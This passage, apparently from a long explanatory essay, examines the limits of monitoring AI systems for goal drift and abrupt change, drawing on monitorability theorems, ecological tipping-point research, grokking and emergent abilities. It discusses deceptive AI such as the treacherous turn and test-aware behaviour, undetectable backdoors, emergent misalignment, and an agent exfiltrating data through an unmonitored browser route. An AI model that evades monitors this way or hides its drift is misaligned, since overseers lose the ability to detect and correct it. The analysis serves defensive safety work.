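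However, the fingerprint doesn't show whether the change matters, because a harmless correction alters it just as a dangerous change does. A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same, if its owner gives it new tools or its users start asking for different things.

Somebody also has to choose the readings in advance. The engineer with one light needs to know whether to wire it to component 2 or component 3, so the prediction horn of the dilemma applies again. A dust monitor in 1908 would have measured the wrong thing to detect lead. Breuer's theorem guarantees that any observer inside a system will miss some differences, but which ones it misses depends on what the designers expected to go wrong.

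### Two runs that leave the same record

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about the second condition, in which the monitor reads only the internal record. This record consists of every input, state, output and log that the system can read. The theorem addresses whether such a monitor can certify that an AI system still serves the goal people gave it. The paper defines certification strictly, so the monitor must be right about every run that the conditions of use permit, with no false alarms and no misses.

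Their Proposition 1 concerns two permitted runs that leave exactly the same record, although the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them. The monitor receives the same input from both runs, so it gives the same answer and is wrong about at least one. Adding monitors of the same record doesn't help, because they and any procedure for combining their votes also receive identical input in both cases. The proof holds for monitors of any size, including ones that aren't computer programs.

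Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bibliography entry that has a plausible title, authors, journal and year. Someone who reads only the paper sees the same text whether or not the cited work exists, so she has to search the published literature to find out. Li and colleagues cite an audit which found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist.

AI agents can have the same problem. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to update a service that the agent can reach only through an alias, a label that stands for the service's real address. If the alias points to the wrong service and every response looks normal, the agent's log will be identical to the log of a successful update. Authenticating the service's identity would distinguish the two cases.

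In this example, the monitor's location makes no difference. An outside auditor with a complete copy of the log has the same problem as a monitor built into the agent. A built-in monitor that could check the service's identity against a trusted register would do better than the auditor. Li and colleagues use the term "reference information" for trusted information of this kind, which comes from outside the internal record. They show that it is enough to settle whether the goal has drifted when any two permitted runs with the same record and the same reference information also agree on whether the goal has drifted. This condition has the same form as the one for detecting a transition, with the record and the reference information together serving as the reading.

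The proposition is easy to prove, so its importance depends on whether such pairs of runs occur in a given use of AI. Li and colleagues accept that this has to be established case by case. Some tasks have no such pairs. For example, if the goal is a program that compiles, the monitor can compile it, and nothing outside the record could change the verdict. The proposition also doesn't show how common the ambiguous runs are where they exist.

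It also does not show that a human has to supply the missing information, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that human judgment is a structural requirement. A sensor or a database could supply it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their case for human judgment rests mainly on authority. Some person or institution has to be entitled to set and revise the goal, and no extra measurement can give a machine that right.

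### Certifying future behaviour

Li and colleagues show that no general method can determine in advance, for every system, whether it will ever change its goal. Developers therefore can't rely on such a proof to replace constant monitoring in every case. The result uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

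For any program, one can build a system that simulates it one step at a time. The system pursues its assigned goal while the simulated program is running and switches permanently to another goal if the program stops. It therefore keeps its assigned goal forever if and only if the program never stops. A method that could certify whether each such system keeps its goal would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Combining several certifying programs or running them on a separate computer doesn't help, because one program could simulate the whole arrangement.

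The theorem covers all systems in a very broad class, over an unlimited future. A developer may still be able to certify a particular system or a restricted class of systems. The theorem also doesn't apply if the certifier may answer "don't know" or if the period is limited. For example, the developer of a deterministic system in a known environment could simulate the next million steps and check the result.

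McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, makes a similar argument from Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result from whether a program stops to other properties of its behaviour. He points out that checking can be infeasible even when it is possible in principle. For example, an agent that chooses among ten actions at each step has $10^{100}$ possible sequences of 100 steps.

These results are a reason to keep monitoring. In the proof by Li and colleagues, the system's action changes from 0 to 1 the moment it switches goals. Nobody can always predict the switch, but anyone watching the actions will see it when it happens. Li and colleagues conclude that people have to check systems while they are running, and they offer a formula for spacing the checks. If the first action under the new goal is irreversible, though, even seeing it immediately may be too late.

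### Monitors that fail along with the system

Both theorems so far describe a monitor that works the same way throughout. Suppose that in the three-component system, the fault that switches component 2 on also reverses the light's wiring. Before the fault, the light is off because component 2 is off. Afterwards, component 2 is on, but the light is still off because its wiring is reversed. The monitor doesn't detect the change, though it would have if the fault hadn't also altered the wiring.

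If $r'$ is the way the monitor responds after the transition, the condition for detecting it becomes

$$r(B) \cap r'(A) = \varnothing$$

The steel ruler fails this condition. A monitor might also fail it if it shares its software with the system it monitors, or if it keeps revising its baseline to match recent behaviour.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, presents this difficulty as a regress. Any physical system has limited capacity, so its processing will sometimes break down. If the system then reasons that it should stop, it relies on the processing that has broken down. A second monitor could check the first, but the second would need checking too, and so on without end. Sarma gives the example of an autopilot in a storm that receives contradictory readings and keeps calculating a course from them, while a human pilot recognises that something is wrong.

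The autopilot example is weaker than the argument it is meant to support, because a very simple program can compare two instruments and disconnect the autopilot when they disagree. The argument also relies on the assumption that every part of a compromised system has failed. A computer with a damaged sound card can still report the damage, because the fault hasn't reached the part that reports it.

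A monitor may miss a fault that affects the judgment people rely on to find it. Li and colleagues mention experiments in which language models, when asked to reconsider their answers, sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones. In another study, a model's earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Models that reasoned at length before answering did better, and the accuracy of one, Qwen3, was still fairly stable at the hundredth turn. So an AI model's ability to check itself may deteriorate along with its work, but it doesn't always.

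Sarma's way out of the regress is an interrupt that involves no reasoning, like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. The comparison from engineering is a watchdog timer. This is a counter that restarts the computer when it runs out, and the main program has to keep resetting it to prevent that. If the program freezes, it stops resetting the counter, and the computer restarts. The timer doesn't have to diagnose the fault or understand what the program was doing. (Sarma thinks that a genuine agent would need an interrupt built into its own architecture, and that AI systems trained by optimisation can't have one. For monitoring, an external interrupt is enough.)

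The timer could fail as well, so the regress has not disappeared. It has become an engineering question about how often the monitor and the system fail together. Suppose the system becomes compromised with probability $p$, and the monitor then fails to report it with probability $f$. The probability of an undetected compromise is

$$pf$$

Suppose the probability of a compromise, $p$, is 1%. If every compromise also disables the monitor, the probability that the monitor fails during a compromise, $f$, is 1, and every compromise goes undetected. If the monitor instead fails 1% of the time, independently of any compromise, the probability of an undetected compromise falls to 0.01%. A second monitor would reduce it further, but only to the extent that it could still work when the first had failed. Engineers can get a useful result without an endless series of monitors, because they can test a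 simple counter thoroughly before using it, and a fault that freezes the software needn't stop the counter.

The watchdog timer is independent of the program it monitors because it checks only whether the program resets a counter on time. It therefore detects a frozen program but not one that has started pursuing the wrong goal, which can keep resetting the counter as before. Engineers can build other simple interrupts, such as a limit on spending or on the number of files an agent may delete. These also work without understanding the agent, but someone has to think of each limit in advance.

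### Is advanced AI impossible to monitor?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly in *On monitorability of AI* (2024) that nobody can monitor advanced AI accurately enough to predict all of its capabilities before they appear. He defines monitoring as observing, understanding and predicting a system well enough to identify advanced capabilities and unsafe effects, and to intervene before they occur. This definition requires much more than establishing that a system has changed, and a smoke detector would not meet it because it responds only after a fire has started.

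Given this definition, his main conclusion is quite modest, since it would be astonishing if people could predict every capability of a complex system. His arguments less clearly support the stronger claim in one of his headings, that monitoring advanced AI is impossible. For instance, he writes that emergent properties can't be detected in advance "by definition". This is true if people call a property emergent only when it surprised them, but then the claim doesn't show how many dangerous capabilities will be surprising.

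Critics object that abilities that seem to appear suddenly were already present in weaker form in smaller models. Yampolskiy replies that this doesn't help with abilities nobody tests for. He is right about that, and it is another case of Collingridge's problem of the incomplete list.

He also compares monitoring to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, arguing that people have to stop a system from learning in order to assess its state. But developers can save a copy of a model and test that. If the original keeps learning, the test results will gradually go out of date, which is a practical problem about how often to test.

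Deception is a harder problem. Yampolskiy discusses the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that cooperates until it is powerful enough to turn against its operators. He also quotes a comparison with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only when somebody was monitoring them. In a test, a rigged engine and a clean one can give the same reading. Testers can tell them apart by measuring emissions in conditions that the engine doesn't detect as a test, but this gets harder as a system gets better at detecting tests.

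Proposition 1 doesn't prove that a treacherous system would be undetectable. A monitor that read only the system's outputs might receive the same evidence from a treacherous system as from an honest one. But the two systems would presumably differ in their internal states, and a monitor that could read and interpret those states might find the difference. No theorem discussed here rules that out, although researchers often can't interpret what they find inside a model.

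A monitor may be practically unable to find some differences even when it has all the relevant data. Yampolskiy describes work by Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues on backdoors in classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Somebody who trains a classifier can plant a hidden mechanism that lets them change its answer by slightly altering the input. In the strongest version, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a classifier with such a backdoor from an ordinary one, even with full access to its code. This is a serious problem for anyone who buys a model from someone they don't trust. The result doesn't imply that models from honest developers contain backdoors, and an outsider who knows the correct answer to a particular input may notice when somebody uses one.

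Yampolskiy still supports monitoring, and recommends an "AI observatory" that would collect information from developers and researchers and improve monitoring tools. Li and colleagues think that detectors with measured error rates can be useful, and McCann allows that several imperfect layers of protection can make a system safe enough for many purposes. As in the earlier example of the cost of mistakes, monitoring can be worthwhile even if it misses some errors.

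### Monitors that are too separate

McCann, whose paper comes from the company Mashin, thinks that monitors fail for nearly the opposite reason to the one Sarma gives. A separate monitor has access only to what the system exposes. It may miss a route by which the system can act, and its information about the system may become outdated when developers add new tools. The log can then differ from what the system does.

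His example is an agent that can send emails, query a database and browse the web. The company checks outgoing emails for sensitive information. While the email filter works perfectly, the agent retrieves sensitive data from the database, encodes it in a web address and sends it out through the browser, which nobody is checking.

McCann adds a calculation. Suppose a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which a system can act, and the system's actions are independent of each other. The probability that at least one of $n$ actions escapes the monitor is

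$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000. These figures sound worse than they are, because an action that nobody monitors is usually harmless. If one action in 10,000 does harm, and harmful actions are no more likely than others to escape the monitor, only about one task in a thousand will contain an unmonitored harmful action, even when each task involves 1,000 actions. The calculation is too optimistic, on the other hand, for an agent that looks for unmonitored routes. If all its harmful actions go through the gap, roughly one task in ten will contain one, and the monitor's 99% coverage will have made no difference.

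His remedy is to build the check into the system so that nothing can bypass it. Programs could calculate freely, but to act, such as by sending an email or changing a database, they would have to submit a request to a single gate. The gate would carry out the request if the program had permission and refuse it otherwise. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because the gate examines only the form of each request and doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

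This would solve the problem of the unmonitored browser. McCann reports machine-checked proofs that every action in such a system passes through the gate. But he acknowledges that the gate will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one, and that developers would have to redesign most existing agents to use it. The gate also doesn't supply missing reference information. If the coding agent has permission to update whatever its alias points to, the gate will approve an update to the wrong service and record it accurately.

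McCann and Sarma describe different faults, so their remedies are compatible. A monitor must be close enough to the system to receive all its actions, and designers should update the monitor when the system acquires new ways to act. But the monitor's standard of correct behaviour, and its ability to apply that standard, shouldn't depend on the system. A bank can do this by routing every payment through one gate while keeping the list of approved recipients on a separate computer that the payment software can't alter. If the bank updates the gate but not the list, it gets the coverage McCann wants without letting the software change which payments count as approved.

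### What statistical detection can still do

The theorems of Breuer and of Li and colleagues rule out perfect discrimination, but an organisation may be satisfied with a monitor that is right most of the time. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs leave a record compatible with both success and drift, and the agent has drifted in one in ten of these. A monitor that approves all the ambiguous runs and judges the others correctly will be wrong about one run in a thousand. That error rate may be acceptable for an agent that sorts emails but far too high for one that controls a power station. The calculation also assumes that the agent isn't trying to produce ambiguous records. If it were, they could be much more common.

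A statistical detector compares each run with a baseline and flags the unusual ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent drifts in 100 of 100,000 runs, and that the detector flags 90% of the drifted runs and 1% of the normal ones. It will raise 1,089 alarms, of which 90, or about one in twelve, are real. The detector is still useful if people can check the alarms against reference information, because they have to examine about 1,100 runs instead of 100,000. They will miss ten drifted runs. If those ten left the same records as normal runs, adjusting the detector to catch them would flag those normal runs too.

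The organisation also needs reference information to know whether the detector finds 90% of the drifted runs or only 50%. Someone has to establish independently which runs had drifted and compare those answers with the detector's. Otherwise, the detector may raise no alarm either because the agent is behaving well or because the detector doesn't respond to the kind of drift that has occurred. Li and colleagues point out that the correct answers to a set of questions can change while the questions stay the same, so a monitor that checks only the questions won't detect the change. For example, if doctors revise the recommended dose of a drug, a medical chatbot that keeps giving the old dose has become dangerous, even though patients' questions and its answers are the same as before.

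Random checks can put a limit on how common such failures are, even when nobody knows what kind of failure to expect. Suppose auditors choose 300 runs at random, check each one fully against reference information, and find no drift. If the agent had drifted in 1% or more of its runs, the probability of this result would be at most

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

so the auditors can conclude with about 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%. They don't need to understand how the agent works, and the agent can't evade the check if it doesn't know which runs they will choose. But their conclusion covers only the period from which they drew the sample. If the agent changes the next day, they will have to draw another sample to find out.

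## Do abrupt changes give warning before they happen?

Random checks show how an agent behaved while auditors were sampling it. A warning before a change would be more useful, because people could prevent the change instead of correcting it. Ecologists and climate scientists have studied such warnings for longer than AI researchers, because lakes, fisheries and climates sometimes change abruptly after seeming stable for a long time.

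### Tipping points and slow recovery

A shallow lake can stay clear while the farms around it release more and more fertiliser, because plants on the lake bed hold the sediment in place. At some level of fertiliser the plants die and the water turns murky. New plants then get too little light, so the lake stays murky even if farmers return to the amount they used just before the plants died. A tipping point is the level of a slowly changing condition, here the fertiliser, at which the system's present state stops being stable.

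Near some tipping points, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Scientists call this critical slowing down. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) trace the idea to physicists who studied magnets. Marten Scheffer, Stephen Carpenter and other ecologists later used it to look for warning signs in ordinary records.

The standard equation for this kind of tipping point, which Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, also use, is

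$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r - x^2$$

where $x$ is the state of the system and $r$ is the slowly changing condition. While $r$ is positive, the system has a stable state at $x = \sqrt{r}$ and an unstable one at $x = -\sqrt{r}$. A disturbance that pushes it below the unstable state sends it into collapse. Smaller disturbances die away at a rate of $2\sqrt{r}$, so they take a time of $1/(2\sqrt{r})$ to shrink to about 37% of their original size. This takes 0.5 time units when $r$ is 1, 5 units when $r$ is 0.01, and 50 units when $r$ is 0.0001. At $r = 0$ the two states merge and disappear, and nothing holds the system in place.

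Nobody can disturb a whole climate to see how quickly it recovers, but weather and other accidents disturb most systems all the time. Scientists can therefore look for slow recovery in the fluctuations. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, describe a simple model for doing this:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

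Here $x_t$ is the system's distance from its normal state at step $t$, and $a$ is the fraction of that distance that remains one step later. As recovery slows, $a$ approaches 1. It is also the autocorrelation of the record, meaning the correlation between each observation and the next. If the noise has variance $s^2$, the variance $V$ of the record settles where $V = a^2V + s^2$, which gives

$$V = \frac{s^2}{1-a^2}$$

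| $a$ | What is left of a disturbance of 10 after ten steps | Variance of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.33 $s^2$ |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 5.3 $s^2$ |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 50 $s^2$ |

Rising variance alone does not show that a system is becoming less stable. A system that moves from $a = 0.5$ to $a = 0.9$ has roughly four times its old variance, but so does a stable system whose random shocks have doubled in size. Autocorrelation rises only in the first case, so it makes sense to track both measures. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that a new sensor can produce false trends in both, because its errors differ from those of the old one.

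The theory has worked in some experiments. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the new food web was fully established. The food web was already reorganising when they appeared, so they did not clearly precede the change. In *Early warning signals* (2013), Boettiger, Ross and Hastings describe similar results with yeast and cyanobacteria in the laboratory. They also point out that ecologists understood the lake well enough to expect an abrupt transition. Someone monitoring an unfamiliar system would not know what kind of change to expect or roughly how it would unfold.

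### Abrupt changes without a warning

Slower recovery is a sign of one route to an abrupt change, in which a stable state gradually weakens until it disappears. In mathematics, a bifurcation is the point at which such a state appears, disappears or loses its stability. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish this route from two others and show all three in a simple model of the Earth's climate.

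On the second route, random shocks push the system out of a state that is still stable. The average wait for this to happen grows in proportion to

$$e^{\Delta V/\sigma^2}$$

where $\Delta V$ measures how deep a valley the system sits in and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. If $\Delta V/\sigma^2$ is 12, doubling the noise reduces it to 3, and the expected wait becomes about 8,100 times shorter. The system recovers from small disturbances as quickly as it did before. Its variance does rise, because the shocks are larger. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes count an alarm in this situation as a false positive, since no bifurcation is near, though a manager would still have reason to worry.

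On the third route, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) explains that in such cases a stable state exists at every moment, but it moves. A marble stays in a shallow bowl that someone slides slowly across a table but rolls out if they jerk the bowl, even though the bowl keeps its shape.

Suppose the stable state moves a distance $c$ at each step, and the system closes a fraction $k$ of the gap. The system settles into trailing by $c/k$. With $c = 0.2$ and $k = 0.1$, it trails by 2. If it can recover only from displacements smaller than 3, it is safe at this speed, but at $c = 0.4$ it would need to trail by 4, so it tips. The recovery rate $k$ is 0.1 in both cases, so monitoring only the autocorrelation would have given no warning. In this case, it is better to measure how fast the surroundings change than how the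 system fluctuates.

A single large shock can also cause an abrupt change, as when one hot season bleaches a coral reef. Nobody could have predicted the heat from fluctuations in the reef's earlier record.

Some bifurcations give no warning either, or give a signal opposite to the expected one. Boettiger and colleagues describe a simulated food chain of three species in which slightly larger random changes in the environment drove the top predator to extinction. Neither the variance nor the asymmetry of the population records changed beforehand. In another model, the variance of a prey population fell as growing numbers of predators brought it closer to extinction. Anyone relying on rising variance as the warning sign would have concluded that the prey were becoming safer.

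Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes therefore recommend testing for changes in either direction, or using a model of the particular system to predict the direction. Building such a model requires some idea of how the system might fail, but not when.

### Missed collapses and false alarms

Even when the theory applies, a short record may contain too little information. Boettiger and Hastings tested this on three records: a simulated population under increasing pressure, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and an Antarctic ice core from before a glaciation. For each record, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They then generated 500 artificial records from each model and checked whether a trend in variance could distinguish the two groups. They compared this with a more demanding method, in which they fitted both models to every record and checked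 which fitted better.

| Record | Observations | Collapses caught at a 5% false-alarm rate (variance / fitted models) | False alarms when catching 90% of collapses (variance / fitted models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% / 61% | 49% / 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% / 34% | 81% / 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% / 100% | 93% / 0% |

A method that catches 5% of collapses while raising false alarms in 5% of stable cases is no better than guessing, and variance did about that badly on two of the three records. The fitted models usually did much better. But their perfect score on the ice core comes from artificial records that the same models generated, so it doesn't show that they would catch every real glaciation. Boettiger and Hastings call the test a best case because everything in it followed the assumed kind of transition.

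Researchers often test warning signals on past collapses, which creates another problem. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compare it to a mistake in a California trial. An expert had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the prosecution treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. In a city of millions, several innocent people might match.

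Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations whose conditions never changed, and picked out 266 that had collapsed by chance. Many of these showed rising variance and autocorrelation before the collapse, although nothing had been weakening them. A chance collapse requires a run of bad luck that takes the population far from its normal size. During such a run, each count resembles the one before it, which raises the autocorrelation, and the counts are unusually low, which raises the variance. Other populations began similar declines but recovered, and a study of collapses alone leaves them out. A developer who searches the records of failed AI models for early signs of failure has the same problem, so she also has to find out how often those signs appear in models that didn't fail.

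Some false alarms are systematic rather than due to chance. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the warning signals but never have a critical transition.

The most relevant evidence for a practical monitor comes from real records that include systems that did not collapse. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of indicator on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series labelled as leading up to a critical transition and 242 as not. Methods that combined several species did best, classifying 59% of monthly and 71% of yearly series correctly. Both 95% intervals included 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. A common method that follows one species at a time classified only 29% of yearly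 series correctly.

A machine-learning model called EWSNet did no better. One version recognised 92% of the monthly series that led to a transition, but only 20% of those that didn't, because it raised an alarm in most cases. Another version recognised only 12% of the series that led to a transition, but 77% of those that didn't.

These results may even overstate how well the indicators work, since O'Brien and colleagues chose the data preparation that worked best for the lakes with transitions. But they also had to infer from limited data which lakes had gone through a critical transition, so some of the indicators' apparent errors may actually be misclassified lakes. They also found that plant and animal plankton in the same lake could change in different ways, so someone who monitored only one might have missed the other's transition.

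Even a correct warning doesn't indicate when the change will come or what will replace the present state. Detecting one also takes a lot of data. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes advise using at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation, and a trend requires many such estimates. A regulator who tests each new AI model once, at release, would need many years to collect that much data, and the company would have changed its methods several times in the meantime. During training, however, developers can measure a single model thousands of times.

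### Slow change and moving baselines

A monitor that works as designed can also miss a gradual change. Most monitors compare their readings with a baseline, and many update the baseline so that seasons, new customers and other harmless changes don't set off the alarm. The monitor then changes along with the system, which is one way it can be embedded in what it monitors.

Take a monitor whose baseline is a running average. At each step the baseline moves 1% of the way towards the latest observation, while the system drifts by 0.02. If $g_t$ is the gap between them,

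$$g_{t+1} = 0.99\,g_t + 0.02$$

The gap stops growing at $0.02/0.01 = 2$, where the 1% correction equals the drift. An alarm set to sound at a gap of 3 therefore never sounds. After 1,000 steps the system has moved 20, nearly seven times the alarm threshold, and the baseline has followed it to about 18. A monitor with a fixed baseline would have sounded at step 150.

The monitor fails here because it adapts too quickly to the system. The arithmetic is the same as in rate-induced tipping, where the system failed because it adapted too slowly to its surroundings.

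The monitor with the running average would still sound an alarm at once if the system suddenly jumped by 5. But the alarm would stop after about 50 steps, when the baseline had moved close enough to the new state, whether or not anybody had dealt with the problem. An operator who checked after that might find every reading normal.

Slower updating helps. If the baseline moved only 0.1% of the way at each step, the gap would approach 20, and the alarm would sound after about 160 steps. But a harmless jump of 5 would then keep the alarm on for about 500 steps, and staff might learn to ignore it. No update rate is right for every kind of change, so an organisation that cares about slow drift needs to keep at least one old baseline that it doesn't update.

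Ecologists face a version of this problem when they look for critical slowing down. Before they calculate variance and autocorrelation, they usually subtract a smoothed trend, because an upward drift would otherwise look like a loss of stability. Subtracting the trend also removes the evidence of gradual change, so they have to examine the trend separately.

### Gradual learning behind a sudden improvement

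AI researchers have a big advantage over ecologists. They can save a copy of a model at any point in its training, measure anything inside it, and rerun the training from there. Such reruns are the kind of replication Boettiger and Hastings recommend as the way to avoid the prosecutor's fallacy.

The classic example of an abrupt change in training is grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, learns to handle new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking* and trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles. One network answered its training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on examples it hadn't seen. Someone watching only these two scores would have concluded for most of that time that the network had stopped learning anything useful.

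Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found out what was happening in between. They trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. By taking the finished network apart, they discovered that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles, using the identity

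$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

The network did this at only a few frequencies, each corresponding to a different way of winding the numbers around a circle. Nanda and colleagues could then go back through the saved copies and check how far this method had developed. They measured how well the network performed when they kept only the important frequencies, and how badly it performed when they removed them.

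The network mostly memorised its examples during about the first 1,400 rounds of training. It then gradually built the general method until about round 9,400, while its results on new examples remained poor. Over the next few thousand rounds it lost the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method, and its results on new examples improved sharply. The internal measures had therefore shown progress thousands of rounds before the jump.

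This is strong evidence that an abrupt change in behaviour can follow a gradual change inside a model, but weaker evidence that anybody could have used the measures as a warning. Nanda and colleagues didn't know what to look for until they had studied the finished network, and the important frequencies differ from one training run to another. They would know to look for angles in a second network trained on the same task, but if they were monitoring a large language model that might acquire an unknown dangerous ability, they would have no finished version to study.

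### The dispute over emergent abilities

Developers face a similar question when they compare models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored close to zero, and larger versions, starting at 13 billion, did much better.

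Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, then reaches 35% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. The model has improved steadily, but its test scores make it seem to acquire the ability rather suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

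Researchers can make an ability appear to jump by choosing a score that gives no partial credit, and a finer score would often have given earlier warning. However, the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. If a cyberattack takes ten steps that must all work, and each works independently with probability $p$, the attack succeeds with probability $p^{10}$, which can rise sharply even when $p$ rises smoothly. The jump in danger is then real, but tracking $p$ can still give warning of it.

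Later work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring methods that give partial credit, so the choice of scoring method doesn't explain every jump.

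In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast abrupt jumps in ability. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size than usual. From these results they could predict, in the best cases, whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. This gives advance warning, but only for a task chosen beforehand.

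### Abrupt changes during training

Some researchers look for signals that don't depend on a particular task. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Near a low point of the loss, it measures how quickly the set of equally good models shrinks as the standard gets stricter. If $\varepsilon$ is the amount of extra loss that one is willing to accept, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly as

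$$\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Take two models with only two adjustable numbers, $x$ and $y$. If the loss is $x^2 + y^2$, then $\lambda$ is 1, and making the standard 10,000 times stricter leaves one ten-thousandth of the settings. If the loss is $x^2 + y^4$, then $\lambda$ is 3/4, and one thousandth of them remain. The second model has more freedom to vary without getting worse, and in this sense it is simpler.

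Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient repeatedly while training small models and divided the training into stages at the points where it levelled off. In a small language model, these stages matched changes in what the model had learned, from common pairs of words to longer phrases and then to a mechanism for continuing patterns that had occurred earlier in the same text. The coefficient moved during these changes, and the researchers drew the boundaries afterwards, from the complete curve. The coefficient showed when something was changing but not what, so they identified the changes with tests for structures that earlier researchers had described.

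Emergent misalignment is a more worrying kind of change, and it surprised its discoverers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. A developer who tested the retrained model only on programming would have found the insecure code she expected but missed the harmful answers to other questions.

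Once researchers knew about the effect, they could look for the moment it began. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced it with a very small addition to a model, which let them follow a single direction inside the model throughout training. The direction turned sharply within a short period, and the model's behaviour changed over roughly the same period, most visibly when they amplified the addition. The gradient norm, which is the size of the correction computed at each training step and which developers often record anyway, peaked at about the time of the turn.

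*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) found that the gradient norm, which takes little compute to measure, peaked before the main change in behaviour. But the norm can also peak because of an unusual batch of examples or an unstable setting, so nobody can judge the peak as a warning without knowing how often it occurs in harmless training. Arnold and Lörch also studied it in runs that they already expected to go wrong, much as ecologists choose to study lakes that have collapsed.

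Their way of measuring behaviour is more promising for detecting unknown changes. They compared all of the model's answers at different points in training, then measured how much of the difference came from particular qualities such as alignment or length. This can reveal that a model has changed even if nobody has named the quality that changed. It still depends on which questions people ask the model, and dating the transition accurately requires answers from after it as well as before.

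*Feature Lottery?* (2026) tested whether an internal signal could distinguish a disturbed training run from a healthy one during training. The experiment used DINO, a method for training a network to recognise images without labels. After two epochs (complete passes through the images) of normal training, the researchers changed one feature of the method and trained for ten more. They tracked the ratio $\beta/\beta_c$, which is based on a theory of how concepts form in a network through bifurcations.

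When they switched to very small batches of images, the logarithm of the ratio was 6.98 after 25 batches, against 6.48 in the healthy run. The training loss was 6.869, against 6.809 in the healthy run, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between batches. In the gradual cases, the ratio diverged from its value in the healthy run about eight epochs before the network's accuracy at grouping images did. When they removed a stabilising average from the method, which caused a rapid collapse, the ratio diverged within a single batch.

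Here the researchers had a theory to guide what they measured, and in the gradual cases the signal came well before the visible change. But they chose the thresholds after seeing the results and ran each condition only once, so they caution against treating these figures as detection times for practical use. The signal also didn't show whether accuracy would rise or fall. With very small batches, the early separation came before accuracy improved, so an engineer who stopped training at the first warning would have prevented the improvement.

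## What have monitors of deployed AI systems caught and missed?

Researchers who deliberately disturb a training run can compare it with a healthy one. Developers seldom have such a comparison for a deployed model. They have to rely on the model's answers, any reasoning it writes out first, and the logs of the computers it uses. The simplest way to judge whether the model still behaves as it did when last checked is to ask it.

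### The model as its own monitor

Language models learn from much human writing about inner life, so they can describe their own states fluently whether or not the description is true. Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by deliberately changing the models, so the right answer was known in advance.

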